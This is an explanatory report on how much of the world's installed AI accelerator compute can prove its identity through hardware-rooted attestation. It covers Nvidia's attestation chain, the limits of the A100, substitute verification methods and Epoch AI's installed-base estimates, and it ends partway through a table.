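# How much of the world's installed AI computing power can prove its identity through hardware-rooted attestation

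## What hardware-rooted attestation is, and what "capable" can mean

Hardware-rooted attestation lets a chip produce a signed report of its identity, configuration and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), which an outside party, called the verifier, can check. It is "hardware-rooted" because the signature depends on a secret that the maker fixes in the silicon at the factory, where software on the machine can't read or replace it. Server processors offered attestation before AI accelerators did. Accelerators are data-center chips built mainly for AI calculations, and the most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia introduced attestation with its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100.

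A rule about where AI chips may go, or what their owners may do with them, is easier to check if the chips can identify themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses two such uses. A chip that accurately reports its location would let its owner show that the chip has not gone to a restricted buyer, and a check on how an operator has wired a cluster together could support a cap on the number of linked accelerators. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs. Some cloud providers outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence,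 Nvidia's monitoring service for GPU fleets, to verify for Commerce Department audits which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Remote checks like these are only as reliable as the chips' proof of identity, so the share of the world's AI computing power in chips able to attest is roughly the share that such checks could cover. Inspectors would have to rely on paperwork and site visits for the rest.

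The method uses public-key cryptography. The holder of a private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that a signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. A certificate is a document in which one party signs a statement about another party's public key, for example that it belongs to a particular chip. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that is easy to compare and changes if the data changes.

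Security checks inside a chip depend on earlier checks, starting with the hardware root of trust, which consists of fixed circuitry and boot code. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a chain of trust in which each layer of software guarantees the next, starting from a root that the user has to take as given. They say the user can do so because nobody can change the root after manufacture and its designers can verify it formally, by mathematical proof.

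### One attestation, step by step

The sequence below is for an Nvidia H100. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure is the same for a single GPU of the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia has not published a full specification, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver code and intercepting the certificates and reports that passed through it.

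Hardware-rooted attestation begins at the factory, where Nvidia generates a key pair for each H100 and burns the private half into fuses that cannot be reset. This device identity key is unique to the chip, and only a small security processor inside the GPU can use it. Nvidia makes the same claim in stronger terms for Blackwell, saying that software, firmware and the host machine never have access to the fused key. Nvidia uses the public half to issue a certificate for the device. An operator therefore cannot copy one chip's identity onto another chip or a program that imitates one.

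A verifier uses a chain of five certificates to check that a public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. At the top is Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. Below it are certificates for the chip model, the authority that provisions devices, the individual device, and the key that signs the attestation report. The GPU supplies the bottom two and the driver supplies the others. The operator of the machine running the driver may be the person under inspection, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could create a fake root, sign a false chain beneath it, and pass off a counterfeit GPU as genuine.

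When the GPU starts, permanent code in the silicon checks the first loadable piece of firmware and runs it, that piece checks the next, and so on. In a measured boot, the chip also records hashes of what it loads. These hashes are the "measurements" that the verifier later inspects. The H100 also combines certain firmware measurements with its fused secret to compute another key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. Changing the measured firmware changes the attestation key, so the replacement firmware cannot sign reports with the previous version's key.

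None of this shows that the chip is present today, so the verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge, and the GPU has to include it in the report it signs. Without the challenge, an operator could record one good report, sell the chip, and replay the recording for years. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, also makes this step central, because a correct signature on an unpredictable challenge has to come from a device that holds the key.

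An operator can still get around a challenge by forwarding it to a genuine chip in another country and relaying the answer. Location checks therefore also time the reply. Attestation identifies the chip, and because signals take time to travel, a quick reply to a server at a known location limits how far away that chip can be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, judges such ping-based checks, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible way to verify location, though it also warns of significant shortcomings.

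The GPU returns a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block that identifies the firmware and driver versions. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key. The report passes through the host computer, where the operator can intercept it, but any change to its contents invalidates the signature.

A valid signature guarantees that the measurements came from the chip, but not that they are the right ones. To check that, the verifier reads the version identifiers in the report and fetches the matching reference integrity manifests from Nvidia, which are signed lists of the values that genuine firmware and drivers should produce. It checks the signatures on the lists, again with a root certificate of its own, and then compares the values one by one. If any value doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. Both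 tampered firmware and unapproved security settings fail this check.

A certificate can also become untrustworthy after Nvidia has issued it, for instance because someone has extracted the key. Nvidia runs an online status service that lists revoked certificates, and the verifier queries it about the certificates in the chain. On the H100, this check happens before the verifier requests the report. Nvidia also allows verification on machines with no outside connection, but warns that local revocation data may be out of date.

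The last step is a pass or fail verdict. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity, running recognized firmware in a recognized configuration, answered this challenge. It doesn't show who owns the chip or what program is running on it. The verdict also depends on Nvidia at almost every point, since Nvidia operates the remote verification service, the library of reference values and the revocation service. Even a separate verifier may rely on Nvidia. For example, one Intel service checks evidence from processors itself but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. A valid signature is strong but not conclusive evidence, because researchers have published attacks that weaken attestation on some hardware, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its keys.

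### Serial numbers, signed firmware and confidential computing

A data center's list of its GPUs and their serial numbers is useful if the operator is honest, but it proves little otherwise. Management software reads each number from the chip and reports it, and whoever controls the machine controls that software. Serial numbers also aren't secret, so anyone who has seen one can repeat it. Reported identity is easy to confuse with attested identity because one product may handle both. Fleet Intelligence uses a small program on each server to collect inventory, temperature, power and error data from Hopper GPUs as well as newer ones. But Nvidia offers the signed, cryptographic check only on Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. An H100, which is a Hopper GPU, can therefore appear on a monitoring dashboard with a name and location even though its identity hasn't been attested.

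Signed firmware is closer to attestation. The chip runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from its maker. Nvidia has authenticated GPU firmware in some form since Volta (the V100), and over the next two generations, ending with Ampere (the A100), it added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and defenses against induced hardware faults. Hopper introduced the on-chip root of trust and measured, attested boot. The earlier GPUs check their firmware before starting but produce nothing that an outsider can verify.

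Attestation is useful even to the owner, because signed firmware alone does not guarantee that a GPU is secure. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint from the same research group, points out that properly signed firmware may still contain vulnerabilities or may be a version that Nvidia has since revoked. Anyone with access to the host can also change the GPU's security settings without changing the firmware. A signed report exposes both problems because it covers firmware versions and settings.

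Confidential computing (CC) combines attestation with isolation and encryption so that a customer can run work on somebody else's machine without exposing the data to that machine's operator or other software. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, requires in its definition that the protected environment be hardware-based and attested. On an Nvidia GPU, the operator switches on CC mode and resets the chip. Hardware firewalls then block the host from accessing most of the GPU, and data is encrypted when it moves between the CPU and GPU.

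Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the entire register space that an H100 exposes to its host, making about four million reads with CC mode off and about four million with it on. With CC mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value and most of the rest returned errors. With CC mode on, 0.02 percent returned a value and 99.78 percent returned zero. An inspector who only wants to know which chips are in a building does not need this concealment.

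The GPU is also only one part of such a system. The customer's data passes through the server's main processor, which therefore needs its own protections. In the configurations that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, these are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Intel offers attestation of the GPU alone but notes in its documentation that this is not a complete confidential-computing solution.

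### Four tests of "capable"

A statement that some percentage of AI chips "can attest" may thus refer to what is built into the chip, what its maker has released, or what the whole server supports. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

| Test | What a chip has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Key | It has a device identity key. |
| Outside check | An outsider can verify its attestation in at least one mode that the maker has released. |
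| Ordinary operation | The outside check works without CC mode. |
| Full CC | The whole system around it supports confidential computing. |

A chip passes or fails the key test at manufacture, and nothing that happens later changes the result. This is also the most lenient of the four tests, because a chip can pass even if its maker hasn't provided the certificates, reference values and software that an outside inspector needs to make use of the key. This matters most where one company designs, owns and operates its own accelerators, because it could check their keys itself without giving anyone else the means to do so.

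Whether outsiders can check a chip's identity can change over the chip's life. Nvidia put an identity key into every H100, but confidential computing on the chip entered early access only in July 2023 and general release in February 2024. Chips already in service had the key, and a software release made it usable to outsiders. Estimates for 2023 and 2026 could therefore differ for the same physical chips. The word "released" in the definition excludes features that a maker has announced but not yet made available.

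The ordinary-operation test is included because CC mode requires a suitable processor and a protected virtual machine, and it switches off the performance counters that engineers use to tune their programs. It can also reduce speed. On an HGX B300 server running a Qwen 3.5 language model, Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. These losses are modest, but an inspection regime that depended on CC mode would have to persuade or oblige operators to reconfigure working clusters, which a regime that works in ordinary operation would avoid. Fleet Intelligence is an example of attestation in ordinary operation. Its program on the server gathers signed evidence from the GPU while the machine is in service, sends it to Nvidia's verification service, and records a pass or fail daily or on demand.

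It is tempting to read the four tests as a ladder, each harder than the one before. That holds only at the bottom. A chip that passes the outside check has to have a key, and a chip that passes either ordinary operation or full CC has to pass the outside check. Beyond that point the ladder splits. Write K, O, N and F for the sets of chips that pass the key, outside-check, ordinary-operation and full-CC tests. Then

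N ⊆ O ⊆ K and F ⊆ O ⊆ K,

but neither N ⊆ F nor F ⊆ N holds. The share of computing power that passes the key test can never be smaller than the share that passes the outside check, whereas the ordinary-operation share may turn out larger or smaller than the full-CC share.

Nvidia's products show that support for confidential computing (CC) and support for attestation in ordinary operation do not always go together. According to its installation notes, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, in systems that are not in CC mode. It supports Hopper GPUs without attestation. An H100, which is a Hopper GPU, can therefore run full CC when paired with a TDX processor but cannot attest through the agent in ordinary operation. A supported Blackwell GPU in a server whose processor has neither TDX nor SEV can attest in daily use, but the system cannot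 run confidential workloads.

The Blackwell case also complicates any count. Whether a chip has a key depends only on its model, so sales figures by model are enough to estimate how many chips have one. But full CC also depends on the server's processor, firmware and layout, so two identical GPUs can differ on it if their buyers install them in different servers.

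## Why an update cannot give an older chip a hardware root of trust

A software release can change a chip's result on the outside-check, ordinary-operation and full-CC tests, but it can only make use of a device identity key that is already in the silicon. This is why people often describe the A100 and other older chips as beyond repair. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To attest, a chip needs a secret that no software on the machine can read.
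2. Somebody has to place that secret in the chip and certify it while the maker still controls the chip.
3. Whoever holds the machine can read or copy any firmware that the maker sends later.
4. A key that arrives in an update therefore proves only that its holder has the update. It doesn't show which chip the holder has, or even that the holder has a chip.

The conclusion that an update cannot add a hardware root of trust holds for a chip that has no key, though the premises about copying and the factory both need some correction. The A100 may not be such a chip, because Microsoft has described A100s with keys that Nvidia installed during manufacture.

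### Sending a key in an update

Nvidia could put a signing key into a firmware update for GPUs built without one. If the update were unencrypted, anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and use it to sign attestation reports on a laptop. Encryption would make this harder, and Nvidia had added encrypted firmware to its GPUs by the Ampere generation, so an owner might never see the key.

But encryption doesn't stop the owner from copying the file. For one file to work on every chip, all the chips need the same decryption key. Nvidia's documentation for the DGX A100, a server built around A100 GPUs, describes this kind of arrangement, with one encryption key for each class of firmware. If the GPU's own firmware works the same way, the update will run on any A100, and every A100 that runs it will sign with the same key. A verifier would learn that some A100 had answered the challenge,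 but not which one.

Nvidia could not instead prepare a separate update for each chip and encrypt it so that only that chip could open it. That would require a secret unique to the chip, and an unkeyed chip has none.

A more promising design would have each chip generate its own key pair after the update and send Nvidia the public key. But the operator controls the connection between the chip and Nvidia, and could instead send a public key generated by a program imitating an A100. Nvidia could screen out imitations by hiding a shared password in the encrypted update, but once someone extracted the password from a single chip, anyone who had it could imitate any number of A100s.

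The new private key would also have to survive a power cut, and an update can't add memory to the chip. If the GPU stored the key in flash memory on its circuit board, encrypted under a key that all A100s share, the operator could copy the memory's contents to another A100, which would then have the first GPU's identity. An operator could sell a hundred GPUs, keep one, and load the hundred identities onto it in turn as challenges arrived.

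### Adding a key after the factory

A key can be installed after a chip leaves the factory, although the factory is a convenient place to do it. A verifier needs to know that the private key was only inside a genuine chip when somebody certified the public key. An inspector could establish this years later by examining the GPU, loading firmware signed by Nvidia that makes the chip generate a key pair, and certifying the public key on the spot.

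Supervised re-enrolment of this kind prevents imitation, but the chip still needs permanent memory that Nvidia's firmware can write to and other software cannot read. Unused fuses could serve as that memory. The A100 blocks older firmware from loading, and chipmakers often implement that protection with fuses that record the oldest permitted version, so the A100 may well have fuses that firmware can set. Nvidia would have to say whether enough of them are free and whether the hardware can hide them from other software. Even then, a trusted person would have to visit every machine or have its GPUs sent in, which is closer to a product recall than to an update.

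A chip can also derive a secret key from its own physical structure. When a chip powers on, tiny manufacturing differences make each memory cell tend toward 0 or 1. The pattern over thousands of cells is fairly stable on one chip but differs between chips. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns such variation into a key, using stored error-correction data to remove noise. The chip recomputes the key each time it starts, so it doesn't need to store the key, and copying its flash memory to another chip would not copy the key.

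In principle, signed firmware could use a GPU's memory cells as a physical unclonable function (PUF), deriving a secret key from the pattern they hold at power-on, even if the GPU's designers never planned for it. The firmware would have to read the cells before anything overwrote them, and the hardware would have to stop all other software from reading the same pattern. A PUF could remove the need for a factory-installed secret, but a trusted person would still have to handle each chip once to enroll its new public key, because Nvidia has no other way of knowing that the key comes from a real GPU.

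GPU fingerprinting, which Tee and Happel consider as an aid to location checks, is a weaker way to use variation between chips. A fingerprint that ordinary software can measure isn't secret, so an operator who has measured a chip may be able to imitate its results. The fingerprint could help an inspector recognize a GPU seen on an earlier visit, but it is poor evidence when sent over a connection the operator controls.

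### What the A100 has

The A100 has a root of trust, so the common claim that it has none is wrong if taken literally. Nvidia (2022), in its product brief for the A100 80GB PCIe, a plug-in card, describes a "primary root of trust within the GPU chip." This root makes the GPU start only with authentic firmware, protects firmware upgrades and prevents a return to older versions. It can also block firmware updates from the host machine, although someone has to turn that protection back on after every GPU reset. According to the brief, the on-chip root does not provide firmware attestation or key revocation.

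Some A100 cards do have both features, because Nvidia put a second security chip, the CEC1712, on the circuit board. This chip checks the GPU's stored firmware before letting the GPU start. But in a customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, Nvidia announced that, because of a severe shortage of CEC1712 chips, it would also offer versions of the A100 80GB and five other Ampere cards without one. Nvidia expected the GPU's built-in root of trust to be enough for most customers and recommended these versions to buyers who wanted the shortest delivery times.

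Two A100 80GB cards with the same computing power can therefore differ in whether they support firmware attestation. A buyer can tell them apart by the part number on the back, but sales figures for the model don't separate them. The second chip is also used outside plug-in cards. Nvidia's release notes for the *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 21.11.4* list firmware for a CEC1712 on the sled that holds the server's GPUs.

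A report from the CEC1712 is weaker evidence than a report from the GPU itself. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one contributor explained that the external security chip on Hopper boards attests itself and the contents of the board's flash memory. If the A100's CEC1712 works similarly, its report identifies the board and the firmware stored there, so a GPU moved to another board would lose that identity. Nvidia also doesn't explain in the product brief who certifies the CEC1712's key or how an outsider would check it.

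A confidential-computing trial on Microsoft's Azure cloud is harder to reconcile with the usual claim. Before Hopper reached customers, Nvidia and Microsoft tested Ampere Protected Memory (APM) on the A100. APM reserves a region of GPU memory that the host and neighboring GPUs cannot read, and encrypts data entering or leaving it. Nvidia built APM by adapting a protection its GPUs already had for copy-protected video.

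Microsoft invited customers to a private preview of virtual machines with up to four A100s each. It told them that the GPUs supported attestation based on a unique identity that Nvidia had provisioned during manufacture. In a more technical post, Microsoft researchers described a hardware root of trust in the A100 with its own identity and matching certificate. In broadly the same procedure that the next-generation H100 uses, SEC2, a security microcontroller on the chip, signs a report that, according to the researchers, any outside party could check.

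Nvidia's statements seem to contradict this account. The company lists the on-die root of trust and attested boot as new in Hopper, and its guide to the released tools, *Attestation*, requires an H100 or later. In another forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a customer asked which other GPUs could attest. A contributor replied that APM had supported SPDM, a standard protocol that a device uses to prove its identity and firmware state, but only as a proof of concept. The contributor wrote that the answer at that time was "effectively just Hopper."

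Nvidia's documentation still contains traces of the earlier work. *GPU Claims*, which defines the results that Nvidia's verification software can return, describes one check as passing when the GPU's architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER." This is weak evidence of support for the A100. The same line omits Blackwell, although Blackwell GPUs can attest, so the wording is probably out of date.

Most likely, Microsoft described what the silicon could do in a special mode with special firmware, while Nvidia described what it sold and supported, so both could be right. Microsoft worked closely with Nvidia on the preview and gave specific details, so its account is good evidence that at least some A100s have a device identity key, but not proof that every A100, including the earliest, has one. Nvidia could settle this by publishing device certificates for ordinary A100s.

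For a count of capable chips, the A100's result on the key test is therefore uncertain. It fails the outside check because Nvidia never released the APM attestation tools beyond a private preview, so it also fails the tests for ordinary operation and full CC. The CEC1712 doesn't change these results because the tests concern a key in the accelerator itself.

### When the key is present and the software is missing

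A software update can make a key already in a chip usable, as happened with the H100. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, by the confidential-computing software maker Edgeless Systems, notes that the chip reached the market in late 2022. Owners had no released software for using the key until the early-access version of July 2023, more than half a year later.

To make the feature work, Nvidia had to write new secure firmware and microcode, extend its driver and set up a process for verifying reports. To try the first release, an owner needed a minimum GPU firmware version, a new driver and, in Nvidia's example configuration, a server with an AMD Milan or later processor. Owners did not have to send their GPUs back, because Nvidia had already done the work that requires physical control of the chip.

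Commercial services took longer to appear. In November 2023, Microsoft announced a preview of Azure virtual machines that paired the H100 with AMD processors supporting encrypted virtual machines. *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024) dates general availability of the H100 feature to the last week of April 2024, later than the February date given earlier. On either date, software alone enabled attestation on chips that Nvidia had sold as early as 2022.

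If every A100 has the key Microsoft described, Nvidia could in principle do the same for the A100. It would have to release suitable firmware, reference values and certificates, and support them on machines that are several years old.

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to estimate a GPU's location by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to Business Standard, an Nvidia official said the feature would come first to Blackwell, which has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere. The official said Nvidia was also examining options for those two older generations, but did not promise attestation for either.

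The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available on May 11, 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia does not list Ampere among the supported generations, so A100 owners have gained nothing from this effort so far. Hopper owners have gained monitoring but not attestation.

A timing check without attestation would be of limited use on an A100 because the host computer can answer the challenge in place of the GPU. A quick reply shows that a computer is nearby, but the GPU may be elsewhere.

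### Substitutes for chips without a key

If a chip can't identify itself, a verifier can look for something nearby that can. These substitutes differ in what they identify and in what they would still let a dishonest operator do.

| Substitute | What it identifies | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Security module in the host server | The server | Remove or replace the GPUs |
| Security chip on an added board | The added board | Attach the board to a different GPU |
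| Sealed enclosure | The enclosure | Defeat the seal and change the contents |
| Physical inventory | The boards that an inspector examines, on that day | Move the GPUs between visits |

Many servers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. A TPM can sign a record of the software that the server loaded at startup, so a verifier can check that the operator hasn't replaced the operating system with one that misreports its GPUs. But the operating system still has to rely on the serial number that each GPU reports, and another device could report the same number.

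A verifier could make the deception harder by setting the server a heavy calculation with a short deadline. A correct and timely result would show that the server had access to about the right amount of computing power, but not which GPUs had done the work.

The TPM also requires some cooperation from the owner. Nvidia's *DGX Station A100 Firmware Known Issues* explains how to disable the TPM in that workstation's setup menu and notes that earlier versions had it disabled by default. Inspectors could treat a missing TPM report as a failed check. A virtual TPM, such as the one in Microsoft's A100 preview, is even less directly tied to the GPU because it identifies a virtual machine rather than a physical server.

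An added board with its own security chip would sit closer to the GPU. Nvidia already uses separate security chips in new equipment. In the GB200 NVL switch system, which connects Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia stores each identity key in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the component. These keys identify the equipment because Nvidia installs and certifies them itself. A board added to an A100 server years later has no such certified link to the GPU. It could cut off the GPU's power or data connection when a check failed, but an owner with basic tools could bypass it unless something protected the connection.

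A sealed enclosure is one way to provide that protection. An inspector would examine the GPUs, close them inside a case and activate a security chip that erases its key if anyone opens the case. As long as the seal held, a signed reply from the case would be good evidence that the same GPUs were still inside. But GPUs fail, and each repair would require another inspection before signed replies could be trusted again. Data centers would also need enclosures that allow enough cooling without giving anyone access to the hardware.

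Physical inventory needs no new hardware. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect equipment after delivery to check that it remains at authorized sites, but has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or penalties. An inspector can compare labels with sales records and connect a trusted computer to the GPUs to avoid relying on the operator's software. Because the labels are on the boards, the inspector also has to look for signs that someone has moved a label or replaced a GPU.

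Inspectors don't have to examine every GPU. If a fraction d of the GPUs on a large site's list are missing and an inspector checks n entries at random, the probability of finding at least one missing GPU is about

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. This assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and that the operator has no time to bring in substitutes. Even if every chip in the sample is present, the result applies only to the day of the visit, whereas a verifier can at any time challenge a GPU that has its own key.

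## The installed base: which chips are counted, and in what unit

The share of computing power that can attest is measured against the installed base, which is all the AI accelerators that makers have delivered and that are still in service. Nobody publishes a census of these chips, and most makers don't disclose how many they sell. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They cover cumulative sales, which have to serve as a proxy for the installed base.

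According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the chipmakers it follows had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives an older total of more than 15 million. That total misses most of the last quarter of 2025 because Nvidia's latest reported quarter at the time had ended in October.

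### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data-center "compute" revenue every quarter, but does not consistently break it down by model. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of it comes from hardware, divides it among GPU models using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For each model in each quarter,

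units = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was about $11 billion. Nvidia sells most B200s in Grace-Blackwell systems, for which Epoch AI uses a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At those prices, the revenue corresponds to 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs. The prices are uncertain because large buyers negotiate discounts privately and some of the revenue pays for other parts of the server.

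Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, and its executives have said custom accelerators bring in roughly 65 to 70 percent of it. After allowing for Broadcom's other customers, Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7 to 7.5 billion on TPUs in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025. To get a price per chip, it estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. By its estimates, a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays around $4,100 for it.

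The TPU estimate also depends on which TPU versions Broadcom was making in each quarter, and neither company says much about the mix. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its estimate to assume that production moved to new TPU generations sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revised estimate had only 5 percent more TPUs than the old one but 36 percent more TPU computing power.

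Amazon's main accelerator is the Trainium2. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million of them, based on satellite images of data centers, Amazon's statements about those sites, and guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed." Epoch AI adopted that figure, which lowered its count by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.74 million H100e. "Landed" could mean delivered or working, but the disclosure is still much better evidence than the earlier estimate.

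For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates, which differ. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower total of 200,000 Ascends, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was the most detailed.

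AMD and Cambricon, two smaller makers, complete the count. AMD disclosed that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing AMD's revenue by price, much as it does for Nvidia. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes its total unit sales, and Epoch AI subtracts an estimate of how many were small embedded chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals for its estimates where it can, and most extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central figure. The intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates combined H100 and H200 sales of 791,000, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The intervals for Huawei need more caution, since Epoch AI calls them "relatively unprincipled." If Bernstein was right about 2025, Huawei's 910Cs would supply about 0.31 million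 H100e, well below the interval of 0.41 to 0.62 million that Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many GPUs of its two latest generations the company had shipped through October, excluding China. His figure is a direct check on the largest part of the estimate.

Huang's figure for Hopper was 4 million GPUs, which is well within the range of Epoch AI's model, whose estimate is 4.3 million. For Blackwell, Huang's figure works out to 3 million, and the model gives 2.54 million, about 15 percent less. Even the upper bounds of the model's quarterly intervals for Blackwell add up to just under 3 million, so the model has probably undercounted Blackwell.

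The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it results partly from Epoch AI adjusting its model to match Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its Nvidia prices higher than intended. Correcting it pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions again, and the cumulative count barely changed.

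There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **Revenue in the wrong generation.** The model may credit Hopper with money that buyers spent on Blackwell. This could account for just under half of the Blackwell shortfall. Removing 0.3 million Hoppers at about $28,000 each frees $8.4 billion, which buys roughly 0.2 million Blackwells.
- **Blackwell prices set too high.** Epoch AI uses the prices of Grace-Blackwell systems. GPUs sold outside those systems are cheaper, so if they made up a significant share of sales, the same revenue would have bought more of them.
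- **Other products in the Hopper total.** Epoch AI's estimates imply about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, against the $100 billion that Huang gave. Some of the difference may be server parts or lesser GPUs.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap. Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to its small print, Nvidia was counting each die, a separate piece of silicon, as a GPU. Each Blackwell package, which a buyer would call one GPU, contains two dies. The model's 2.54 million packages would therefore be about 5 million dies, which is too far below 6 million to be a rounding difference.

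Under Nvidia's convention, each die counts as a GPU, so a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 144 GPUs, although its name and most sales estimates refer to 72 two-die packages. A B200 package is worth about 2.53 H100e. Anyone calculating a share who multiplied the slide's 6 million GPUs by 2.53 would count each package twice, adding about 7.6 million H100e, or more than a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

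The table at the end of this section keeps Epoch AI's modeled numbers so that all the Nvidia rows follow one method. If Nvidia's disclosure is right, the Blackwell rows are too low by about 1.2 million H100e and the Hopper row is too high by about 0.3 million.

### Chips, computing power or electricity

Epoch AI converts a chip to H100e by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. "Dense" means the figure excludes the speedup from skipping zeros in the data, which some makers include in their advertised speeds. AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. An A100 equals about 0.32 H100e, and a B200 in a Grace-Blackwell system equals 2.53.

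The choice of unit can change a share a great deal. Suppose a country has one million A100s and one million B200s. The A100s are 50 percent of its chips. They supply only 11 percent of its computing power:

0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 2.53) ≈ 0.11.

The A100s account for 25 percent of the chips' maximum power draw, because an A100 is rated at 400 watts and a B200 at 1,200 watts. It would be correct to describe the A100s either as half the country's AI chips or as a ninth of its AI compute.

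A chip's share of the installed base depends on the unit used to measure it. At the end of 2025, A100s and their Chinese-market version, the A800, made up about 5 percent of all accelerators sold, 3 percent of their rated power and less than 2 percent of their computing power. B200s made up 9 percent of the accelerators, 18 percent of the rated power and 24 percent of the computing power.

The main unit below is H100 equivalents (H100e), because the question is how much AI computing power remote checks could cover. A count of chips is more useful for planning inspections, since an inspector needs about as long to examine an A100 as a B200. Electricity use is easier to observe from outside a building, but Epoch AI estimates that a data center's total consumption is roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

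H100e is based on specifications on paper and doesn't account for differences in memory, software or how quickly chips exchange data. The B200 and B300, for example, have the same H100e rating even though the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. Epoch AI warns that an H100e supplied by an AMD chip may do more or less useful work than one supplied by a TPU, depending on the job.

The unit probably undervalues new chips for some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a study that also accounted for memory and communication between chips. The study found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. By that measure of capacity, A100s and other old chips would be an even smaller part of the stock.

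### Early A100s and retirements

Epoch AI's Nvidia figures begin at the end of January 2022, but Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020. The count therefore misses about 20 months of sales of the chip that people most often cite as unable to attest.

A rough estimate of the missing chips is possible. In early 2022, Nvidia was selling about 74,000 A100s a month. If sales had climbed steadily from zero to that level, the total over the 20 months would be

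20 × 74,000 ÷ 2 = 740,000.

A different assumption gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If A100 sales grew at that rate up to early 2022, the count leaves out about 800,000 A100s. Both estimates are large compared with the 1.02 million A100s and A800s that the count includes, but the missing chips' computing power is about 0.25 million H100e, or just over 1 percent of the world total.

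Retired chips, by contrast, inflate the count, because Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been replaced. It estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. The table shows how the A100 and A800 count would change if every A100 lasted at least three years, owners retired them at an even rate after that, and none lasted beyond six. It assumes that 740,000 chips are missing from the count.

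| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s in Epoch AI's count | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 |
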